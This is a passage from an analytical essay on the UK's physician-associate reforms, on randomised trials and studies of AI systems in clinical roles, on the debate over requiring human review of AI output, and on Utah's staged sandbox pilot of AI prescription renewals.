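Leng found no convincing reason to abolish either role and no case for leaving them unchanged. The government accepted all 18 of her recommendations on 16 July 2025, the day she published them.

Physician associates were to be called "physician assistants" again and to wear standard clothing, badges and lanyards, so that patients could tell them from doctors without having to ask.

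The most disputed recommendation is that physician associates should not see undifferentiated patients "except within clearly defined national clinical protocols". Clinicians are most likely to miss an unusual illness when a symptom is new. Chesterton's calf pain could have been a strain, but someone had to recognise that calf pain with breathlessness might mean a clot.

New associates were also to spend at least two years in hospitals before moving to general practice or mental health services. Each would have a named doctor as line manager, and doctors would get training and extra time for supervision. An associate could take on more tasks, possibly including prescribing, but only after formal training and certification for each one. This resembles how supervisors entrust tasks to trainee doctors one at a time, and it gives associates a way to progress that doesn't depend on a manager having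 a gap to fill.

### Objections from both sides

Doctors' organisations wanted stricter limits. In July 2026 the BMA (2026) called the recommendations "limited", complained that many were still not in force after a year, and asked the government to ban associates altogether from seeing undifferentiated patients.

Leng's draft of the national protocol, which went out for consultation in October, would allow associates to see some undifferentiated patients (those not yet diagnosed) under conditions. In hospitals, associates would have to work in a team led by a consultant, and a doctor would make the final diagnosis. The BMA responded that this would let the NHS use the role "dangerously" (Pye, 2026, *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients*). A doctor's final diagnosis is a weaker safeguard if the doctor doesn't also examine the patient. If the associate never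 asks about breathlessness, a doctor relying on the associate's notes won't know whether the patient has it.

According to the Doctors' Association UK (DAUK), a campaign group, general practices could give associates patients with "minor ailments" after triage, while a GP checked the list and stayed on site (*DAUK backs BMA concerns over draft PA protocol*, 2026). As with Ontario's psychotherapy rule, someone has to judge how serious the problem is before anyone has properly assessed it. In hospitals, a doctor still in specialty training could supervise up to three associates. What each associate did would depend partly on the supervisor's confidence in them, and the finished protocol would be advisory. DAUK fears that the exception will become normal practice.

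Specialists have begun to set their own limits on the role. In November the Royal College of Radiologists proposed that associates in its fields should not assess patients with new symptoms, prescribe, or plan or deliver radiotherapy (Waters, *PAs' work in radiology defined in draft guidance by college*, 2026). It sees no role for them in diagnostic radiology. Martin McKee, who co-wrote the British review, has signed DAUK's *Physicians standing together* (2026), a letter asking the Royal College of Physicians to reject the draft protocol.

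These doctors could also benefit from tighter limits. In a DAUK survey of more than 680 doctors, 72.6 per cent said they had lost training opportunities by working with associates. Doctors with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but Leng also concluded that concerns often had less to do with associates than with how the NHS trained its doctors. Even so, the doctors' safety argument rests mostly on how hard it is to diagnose someone with a new symptom.

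Associates objected that the government was restricting them without evidence that they were unsafe. Their union, United Medical Associate Professionals (UMAPs), said that employers were dismissing associates or treating them unfairly because of the review, according to Healthcare Management's *Union loses bid for temporary block on medical associate changes*. Supporters of its legal challenge complained that nobody had published an impact assessment before the changes began, as Fitness to Practise News' *High Court considers challenge to implementation of Leng Review* (2026) reports. This criticism is fair, because general practices tend to employ associates where doctors are hard to recruit. Restricting associates may therefore leave some patients waiting longer, and that harm, like a missed diagnosis, is hard to see in the records.

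UMAPs asked the High Court in August 2025 to suspend the changes, and a judge refused within days. In July 2026 Mr Justice MacDonald refused to let the case go to a full hearing (*Notification of the Judge's decision on the application for permission*). The union had argued that there was too little evidence to support the recommendations. He said a court could intervene on that basis only if no reasonable authority would have thought it had enough information. He also said that Leng had acknowledged the gaps and explained why she relied on other kinds of evidence as well, and that disagreement with how she weighed the evidence was no ground for judicial review. The union renewed its application in September, and another judge, Mr Justice Sheldon, reserved his decision.

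MacDonald also allowed the change of title, reasoning that "assistant" was a name for use at work and "associate" remained the legal title. The same person can therefore have different titles at work and in law, even though the reform was meant to reduce confusion.

In 2025 the High Court let the General Medical Council refuse to set limits on what physician associates may do, and in 2026 it declined to hear a case against the government for accepting some limits. The rulings are consistent because the judges considered whether each body had acted lawfully and rationally, not whether associates are safe. With so little evidence, both choices could be lawful and rational.

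### Deciding without outcome data

Physician associates must register with the GMC from December 2026. The law will then determine who may work as an associate, but the rule on which patients they may see is still a draft. Pye (2026) reports in *PA consultation 'lacks transparency' as stakeholders remain unpublished, says BMA* that the government has approached 84 organisations about the draft but won't tell the BMA which ones, saying that it wants to protect the consultation.

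Leng accepted that her evidence was patchy, but thought the dispute too urgent to wait for more research. That seems reasonable for 2025. The better opportunity to gather evidence came ten years earlier, when general practice had fewer than 20 associates and was about to hire many more. The health service could have introduced associates in some areas before others and compared what happened to similar patients.

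Such a study would have had plenty of patients. If 2,000 full-time associates each saw 15 people a day for 200 days a year, they would have six million appointments a year, enough to compare even fairly rare outcomes, such as an emergency admission for a clot in the week after a visit. But someone would have had to record who saw the patient, how ill the patient was and how closely a doctor supervised, and then link those records to later hospital stays and deaths. Leng recommended that safety systems routinely record the staff group involved, which would supply the first of these details.

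Collecting the data late also meant that even a sensible restriction would hurt people who had done nothing wrong, because by 2025 associates had built careers in the role and practices had arranged their appointments around them. A strict ban would stop the NHS from learning whether associates could safely see some undiagnosed patients. The NHS could find out through a national protocol if a few hospitals tried it first and compared their patients' results with those of hospitals that hadn't started.

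## How AI systems perform in clinical roles, alone and under review

Unlike Britain's physician associates, AI systems have been tested in clinical roles in several randomised trials, including one with more than 100,000 participants. The results vary widely, largely because the systems had different jobs. Software that reads a scan gets everything it needs from the image, whereas a chatbot has to get the facts from the patient and, if nobody checks its answer, also has to recognise which patients need a doctor.

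### Second reader

In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, but breast radiologists are scarce. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could replace some second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

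The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, and some of which radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20 per cent more interval cancers with AI. The confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so AI-supported screening was narrowly non-inferior. Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer were correctly cleared.

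The trial provides unusually good evidence because the researchers followed the women long enough to learn which cancers screening had missed. But at least one radiologist read each mammogram, so the trial can't show what would happen if the software cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist.

### Adviser to a clinician

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check their notes for mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, evaluated the tool in live use. Across about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, according to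 *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025).

A randomised trial then tested whether the tool improved patients' outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) gave it to 52 of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, since superseded, to check the notes in the background (Michigan Public, 2026). An expert panel judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of the 4,693 patients whose clinical officer had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the 4,654 others.

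Those raw figures are partly a comparison between clinics, because one clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. In absolute terms, the tool might prevent 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one.

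The tool did improve the notes. Reviewers had about 1.7 times the odds of finding an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan in them, and the tool cost four US cents per patient. One explanation for the lack of a clear benefit is that most of the patients would have recovered whichever treatment plan they received. With a failure rate of 2 per cent, even good advice could prevent few failures in two weeks. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. The researchers found no sign that the tool had caused serious harm, but they didn't set a non-inferiority margin, and they say the trial can't rule out rare harms.

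### Intake under a doctor's review

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a language-model system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a restricted version built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model since superseded. This version could take a patient's history but not give the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment. One component held the conversation, and another checked every reply for individual medical advice and rewrote it if necessary. The system then drafted a note and a message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A doctor could edit the message and send it, or decide to see the patient instead.

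The researchers tested this on 60 cases, which actors played out by text chat. Ten nurse practitioners, ten physician associates and 20 early-career doctors took histories under the same limits. The researchers chose the cases using British government guidance on physician associates. Half the cases involved conditions that associates should be able to manage independently, and half involved conditions beyond that. More experienced doctors reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

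| Result | Guarded AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician associates | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Put the correct diagnosis first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |

AMIE kept to its role about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician associates did. In one conversation in ten, it still gave advice it should have withheld, despite having a component designed only to prevent this. It asked about 64 per cent of the warning signs that the examiners considered important, while the two human groups asked about 40 and 52 per cent.

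The doctors' results probably reflect the set-up more than their ability. They had to type, and they had to avoid telling patients what they thought, although doing so is a large part of a doctor's normal job. Vedadi and colleagues accept that their study probably underestimates clinicians. The nurse practitioners and physician associates were also more experienced on average than the doctors and perhaps more used to taking a history for someone else.

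A later version of AMIE talked to real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had 100 adults chat with it before an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. This version ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which have also been superseded, and could suggest possible diagnoses for patients to discuss with their clinician. A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it, but never needed to.

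Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up what had been wrong with the 98 patients who kept their appointments. AMIE's first suggestion was right for 56 per cent, and its list of up to seven included the right diagnosis for 90 per cent. Doctors who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and the safety of its plans about the same as those of the clinic's staff, but found the staff's plans more practical and cheaper.

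The 90 per cent figure may be too high. No test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the patients, so the study usually had to treat the clinician's opinion as correct, and the clinic had sent that clinician AMIE's list before the appointment. The study also had no comparison group. The fall from 82 per cent with actors to 56 per cent with patients is a good reason not to expect results from simulations to hold in a clinic, although the cases and the models differed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

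### Adviser to the public

Many people consult a chatbot at home, with no clinician involved. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written scenarios from a set of ten. In each scenario, someone falls ill and must decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all since superseded. The control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search.

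When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3 per cent of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 per cent of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

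In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations. They often missed it because the user had left something out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Participants then failed to pick out the correct suggestions, which was hard because only about a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct. Small differences in wording could also change the advice greatly. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

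Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these problems. Scores on medical exam questions mostly didn't. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on questions about a topic while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the matching scenario right. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

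The participants were imagining an illness, and a person in pain might describe their symptoms better or worse. Newer models may be better at asking users for details they left out. The exact figures are out of date, but an exam score still wouldn't show whether a newer model had fixed the problem.

### Autonomous reader

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. Purpose-built software can read photographs of the retina and give a result without a doctor. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* (Hunt, Dai and Abràmoff, 2025) describes this as one of the best-validated uses of medical AI, supported by randomised trials and observational studies that show better outcomes and wider access. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects such software to correctly identify more than 80 per cent of both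 diseased and healthy eyes, judged against a strict standard based on prognosis. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists detected only 30 to 40 per cent of disease by that standard.

General-purpose models did much worse. Hunt and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 on a public set of retinal photographs. GPT-4o, the best of the four, correctly cleared only 63 per cent of healthy eyes when set to catch 88 per cent of disease. All four models have since been superseded, so this result is a poor guide to what current ones can do. But earlier models had done well on medical exams, so the result does show that a regulator needs to test the particular task.

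Eye screening suits an autonomous system for reasons that don't apply to most medical work. The software always analyzes the same kind of photograph to answer one question, and it doesn't depend on the patient to mention the important symptom. Patients with a positive result go on to a specialist.

### What human review adds

In most clinical roles, the usual safeguard is a person who checks the AI system's work. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Review makes care more accurate only if reviewers correct more answers than they spoil, and there is evidence that reviewers both miss wrong answers and change correct ones.

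Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system's recommendation and overlook evidence against it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) looked for it among clinical officers using an earlier version of Penda's tool, which used GPT-4o and gave advice when they pressed a button. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and judged that 115 of the model's responses contained harmful advice. In 67 of these cases, some or all of that advice appeared in the clinical officer's final notes. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had been hurt. Some of the clinical officers may have intended to give the same treatment anyway, which the study could not rule out because it had no comparison group.

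The same clinical officers often ignored good advice. They made no changes in 62 per cent of the visits, and the tool reduced the risk in only about a fifth of the notes that were initially unsafe. In the later randomised trial, the panel examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and considered 92 per cent of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed it fully in 20 per cent of cases and partly in 57 per cent. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 72 per cent of cases.

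Reviewers can also make a good answer worse. In the study of guarded AMIE, the experienced doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in 7 per cent of AMIE's cases and made it worse in 22 per cent. Their edits to the human clinicians' notes improved the diagnosis more often, perhaps because there was more to correct. Bean and colleagues cite two studies that found a similar pattern in other clinical tasks. Radiologists who used AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and physicians who used a language model diagnosed only slightly better than physicians without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the people using it.

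Review is more likely to lower accuracy as a system improves. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a system's mistakes but also changes 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. If the system gets 800 of 1,000 cases right, the reviewer fixes 100 and spoils 40, which raises the total to 860. If a better system gets 960 right, the same reviewer has fewer mistakes to find, so he or she fixes only 20 and spoils 48, and the total falls to 932.

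A lower total of correct answers doesn't necessarily mean worse care, because some mistakes do more harm than others. If the 20 corrections include a missed heart attack and the 48 spoiled answers mostly lead to unnecessary blood tests, patients are probably better off with the reviewer. Studies that count every diagnosis equally can't show whether review improves care.

The value of review also depends on what the reviewer can find out. A doctor who reads only the system's notes can't tell what it failed to ask, and a doctor who signs off an associate's diagnosis without seeing the patient has the same problem. The doctors who watched AMIE's conversations in Boston could talk to the patients afterwards. One asked more about a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected a date that AMIE had got wrong.

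Having a doctor present at every conversation would save no time, though, and busy clinicians may skip a less demanding review. The Boston clinicians said in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. The physicians and nurses in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* expected AI agents to take over some routine work but give them more to check. They also expected to remain responsible for actions they had delegated.

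### The dispute over mandatory review

In August 2026, the bioethicist and former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla published an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA against the assumption that a doctor should always supervise AI. The opening, which appears in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: getting information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. It says that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, a doctor who corrects the AI will probably make care worse. The four writers expect autonomous systems to be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030.

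*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) bases its claim about supervision mainly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but worsened them when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. The article attributes this to algorithm aversion, a tendency, strongest among experts, to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It also predicts that doctors who rely on AI will lose skill, as researchers have already observed in endoscopists.

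The evidence that AI outperforms doctors is less convincing, because most of it comes from simulated examinations or written cases and little from real clinical care. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model put the right diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 difficult cases, while doctors did so in 16 per cent of a subset of them. In another, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors who worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a 2023 randomised trial that was closer to ordinary care, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care.

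Two of them also have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The oncologist Vinay Prasad answered that most JAMA essays come from people who profit from what they recommend. He thought it entirely possible that AI would outperform most doctors at some decisions and that doctors would make its results worse by overriding it, but he saw little use in arguing over predictions.

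Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. He also said that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. Neither point is about whether patients would do better with a doctor or a model. But chest pain is a sensible example, since the patient has no diagnosis yet and a mistake could be fatal.

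Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, raises a more substantial objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He points out that medicine has often improved a measurable step in care without improving patients' health. His example is the Kenyan trial, where the notes got better but the rate of treatment failure didn't clearly change. The trial shows why comparing diagnoses isn't enough, though it can't show how AI would do alone because it tested AI as an adviser.

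A reader who commented on Prasad's article offered another explanation for why doctors add so little in these experiments. Someone has already collected and checked the facts of a written case, so the doctor has nothing to correct. In a clinic, the doctor may be the only one trying to establish what is true. The JAMA paper compares medicine to chess, where by 2017 computers alone were beating the best teams of humans and computers, but a chess computer can see the whole board, while an AI system in a clinic may not have all the facts about a patient.

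Other critics of routine review would replace it. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that physicians are poorly prepared to be the last line of defence. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises proposals that hospitals should, for now, give clinicians a clear and limited part in oversight. In the longer term, the proposals call for regulators to test systems as they would perform with little supervision, and for experts to audit random samples of their work. An auditor with an afternoon for 50 cases can examine each more closely than a doctor with only seconds per case, though an audit comes too late to help the patient concerned.

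In MedCity News' *NYU Langone Health*, two of the hospital system's informatics leaders say they think two tasks will soon need no human review. These are diabetic eye screening, which only about 15 per cent of eligible Americans receive, and adjusting blood-pressure drugs based on readings that patients take at home. Both use objective measurements and follow settled rules.

The JAMA paper's claim about supervision depends on AI alone being better at the whole job, which researchers have shown for very few jobs. For eye screening, the evidence is good enough that a rule requiring a doctor to check every photograph would be hard to justify. The evidence on conversations with undiagnosed patients is not strong enough to make a review requirement hard to justify, but it also doesn't show that a hurried look at a summary protects patients. A regulator who requires review of these conversations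 should also require that the reviewer have enough time and a way to question the patient.

### From test cases to a working role

A written case tests whether a system can reach the right conclusion from facts that someone else has gathered, but in a clinic the facts it starts with may be wrong. Two of the Boston patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their booking, so a test built from the booking records would have scored AMIE on the wrong problem. Both patients left the study because it excluded their actual concerns, one involving pregnancy and the other mental health.

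An AI system can score well on average and still fail to hand over the patients who need a doctor. If 10 of every 1,000 patients who ask to renew their lisinopril need to see a doctor first, a system that renewed every prescription would be right 99 per cent of the time and miss all ten. A more cautious system may leave many patients for someone else to see. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises a study of virtual urgent care in which the AI gave no answer in about a fifth of cases, even though the researchers had selected simple complaints. A clinic therefore needs to know how many patients the system will hand over, as well as how accurate it is on the rest.

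Few researchers measure handovers directly. El Arab and colleagues describe one trial that did, in which 2,164 outpatients dealt with either a nurse or an audio chatbot that called in a nurse when it detected uncertainty. Patients were more satisfied with the chatbot and nurse together than with a nurse alone. The researchers later identified 40 replies that were uncertain or potentially harmful. The system had failed to flag six of them, so a nurse who waited for an alert would not have seen those six.

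In November 2026, El Arab and colleagues reviewed 28 reports on AI agents and related systems in nursing. Only four, including that trial, studied live work with patients. None of the four measured illness or deaths, and none planned in advance to record harm. Their time savings are also uncertain. In one, specialists spent 3.1 minutes with each patient instead of 4.4, but the patients had first spent 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, and the specialists also had to read its report.

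A nurse or doctor kept the final decision in all four reports, so they provide no evidence about what would happen if the AI decided. Most of the other reports used old records, invented cases, classrooms or robots, and nobody in them was making decisions about a patient's care. In several, nurses or other experts rated the output only afterwards, which doesn't test whether they could have stopped a mistake in time. El Arab and colleagues found no study that tested who is held responsible for an AI's error or how an injured patient gets redress.

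## Utah's staged trials of AI prescribing

In 2024 Utah's legislature created a process for letting an AI system make clinical decisions under close supervision and then loosening that supervision in steps. Doctronic's prescription renewal system was the first to use this process for clinical work. By autumn 2026 the state had also approved a system that diagnoses acne and writes the initial prescription.

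### The legal device

The law, Senate Bill 149, created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the state's regulatory sandbox. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" that changes or sets aside a state rule for one company's product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must sign too. For prescribing, that is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice. The agreement's stated purpose is to find out whether the legislature should change the rule, much as California's pilot projects have done for new health workers.

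Doctronic signed its contract in October 2025 and opened the service in January 2026. The contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), commits the licensing division not to act against the company for unlicensed practice when its software renews prescriptions. The division also agrees not to pursue physicians for unprofessional conduct merely because they serve as the named prescriber without contact with the patient.

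That promise is hard to reconcile with the office's public assurance that the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". The promise will matter most in the later phases, when a physician's name may go on a renewal that no physician has read. An injured patient can still sue, which gives the company and the physician a reason to be careful, but the agency that would normally discipline a careless prescriber has agreed not to do so here.

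### What the software may do

Doctronic's software may only renew existing prescriptions from a licensed clinician. It may not start a drug, change a dose or otherwise alter the treatment. The contract's list has 192 entries, including lisinopril, antidepressants, contraceptive pills and anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. It excludes controlled substances, which are legally restricted because people may misuse them. The company also left out all injectable drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

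A patient first proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. If the pharmacy database holds a newer prescription with a different dose, the software must pass the case to a physician. Otherwise, it asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the renewal seems appropriate, it goes to the pharmacy labeled as AI-generated.

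The software must also escalate cases that fall outside clinical guidelines, contain conflicting information or exceed "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to a physician.

The drug list is precise, and ordinary software can enforce it, but the limits that depend on the patient are vague. The contract doesn't state the complexity thresholds, so an outsider can't tell whether a new cough in a patient on lisinopril would exceed them. It also limits how many renewals a patient may get before seeing a clinician, but gives no number.

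### The three phases

Under the contract as signed, the first phase covers 250 patients, and a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second phase, for the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the third phase, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

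Published accounts of the first threshold differ. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's article, puts it at 250 renewals in each drug class, whereas the signed contract sets it at 250 patients in total. The state later changed the rule so that each group of drugs advances separately once the pilot has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve each advance.

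The change makes the first phase much more informative. Under the original rule, most of the first 250 patients might have been taking blood-pressure pills, in which case the state would have learned very little about anticoagulants before the software began renewing them on its own. The contract sorts its drugs into nine classes, and if the new groups are the same, physicians will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

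Under the contract, physicians review every renewal in the second phase, and the state described the same middle step to its medical board. But Dinsmore and Fierce Healthcare describe a sample of about 10 per cent as the next step after the first phase.

### The first five months

The state published results from the first five months in May 2026. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing.

Suppose 1,000 people asked for a renewal and the published percentages held. The software would recommend renewal for 720 and escalate the other 280. The first physician would agree with about 655 of the 720 recommendations (91 per cent) and want more information, such as a laboratory result, about the remaining 65. A second physician would review those 65 and accept about 43, bringing the share of recommendations accepted to 97 per cent. In the other 22 or so cases, neither physician would be willing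 to renew based on the information the software had gathered.

The 97 per cent is thus the share of recommendations that at least one of two physicians accepted. The second physician saw only the disagreements, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. Had the second physician also reviewed the 655 cases where the first physician agreed, that might well have turned up some objections.

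The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, presents the results more favourably. It reports that physicians agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, but if physicians often disagree about renewals, matching one of them doesn't show that a renewal was safe.

Physicians considered about 87 of the 280 escalations (31 per cent) overly cautious. The office welcomed this and, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, said it wasn't rushing to reduce the caution. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the figures from the first five months will be for a more cautious system than the one in use.

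The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they would often fail to notice when it hadn't asked a question it should have. In May, Alan Smith, the medical board's chair, pointed out that patients may also leave out part of their medical history, deliberately or not.

Before the pilot produced any results, the state said that Doctronic's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99 per cent of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). This figure probably came from a company study that Doctronic cited in its proposal, in which treatment plans matched in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Those visits weren't prescription renewals, and the leading diagnosis matched in only 81 per cent of them. Agreement on actual renewals turned out to be 91 per cent.

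About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. An outside security test found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. The office didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

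### What 250 cases can show

A shortcut called the rule of three gives the limit on what a nurse anaesthetist's 300 safe anaesthetics can prove, and it applies equally to prescriptions. If a system seriously harms a fraction *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no serious harm in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For small *p*, this is close to e<sup>−*pn*</sup>, which falls to about 5 per cent when *pn* equals 3. So after *n* cases without serious harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*.

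| Cases without serious harm | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 250 (first phase as signed) | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 (first two phases as signed) | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 2,250 (250 in each of nine groups) | 0.13%, or 1 in 750 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If Utah then renewed 100,000 prescriptions in this way, a rate of 1.2 per cent would mean 1,200 patients seriously harmed. A perfect first phase couldn't rule that out, though probably nobody expects that many. The figure for 2,250 cases also averages over all the drugs. For anticoagulants alone, the state would have only 250 cases and an upper limit of 1.2 per cent.

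Even these figures hold only if somebody notices the harm. The contract requires Doctronic to report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who starts to bleed will go to a hospital, which may have no reason to tell the company. Because a physician approves every renewal in the first phase, that phase's safety record also partly reflects the physicians' work, as the records of supervised physician associates do.

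The third phase would take a long time to fill the gap if the state relied on physicians' reviews. Physicians reading a 10 per cent sample would reach 30,000 renewals only after the software had issued 300,000. The state could learn faster by linking every renewal to later hospital stays and deaths, without having physicians read each case.

In the software's defence, a limit of 1 in 10,000 may be stricter than anything researchers have established for ordinary renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) points out that in many practices a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Running out of medicine also harms patients, and the memo cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated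 with about 125,000 US deaths a year.

The memo acknowledges that these comparisons are incomplete. A pharmacist may remember the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Missing information also matters most in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic's software handles. A better test would compare its patients with similar people who renewed their prescriptions through a clinic, but the contract doesn't require that comparison.

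### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members complained that they learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They argued that every renewal requires someone to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. They also alleged that AI or other financial motives had overridden patient safety.

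The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that physicians were still approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and denied that the state had any financial interest in the outcome. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

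This was a reasonable answer about the first phase, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later ones. If each renewal needs a clinician's reassessment, it isn't enough for a physician to read one in ten a month later. The board's argument also depends on clinicians actually reassessing patients at each renewal, which the office's memo gives reasons to doubt.

Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. All eleven were doctors or physician assistants, and neither of the two public members signed. The signers may have wanted to protect their market, but unlike North Carolina's dental board, they could only advise. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), the board unanimously ratified the letter on 21 May, with both public members present, and voted to meet with the AI office to discuss how to regulate the pilots.

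Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Axios that the company was "participating in the process as designed", with physicians involved throughout.

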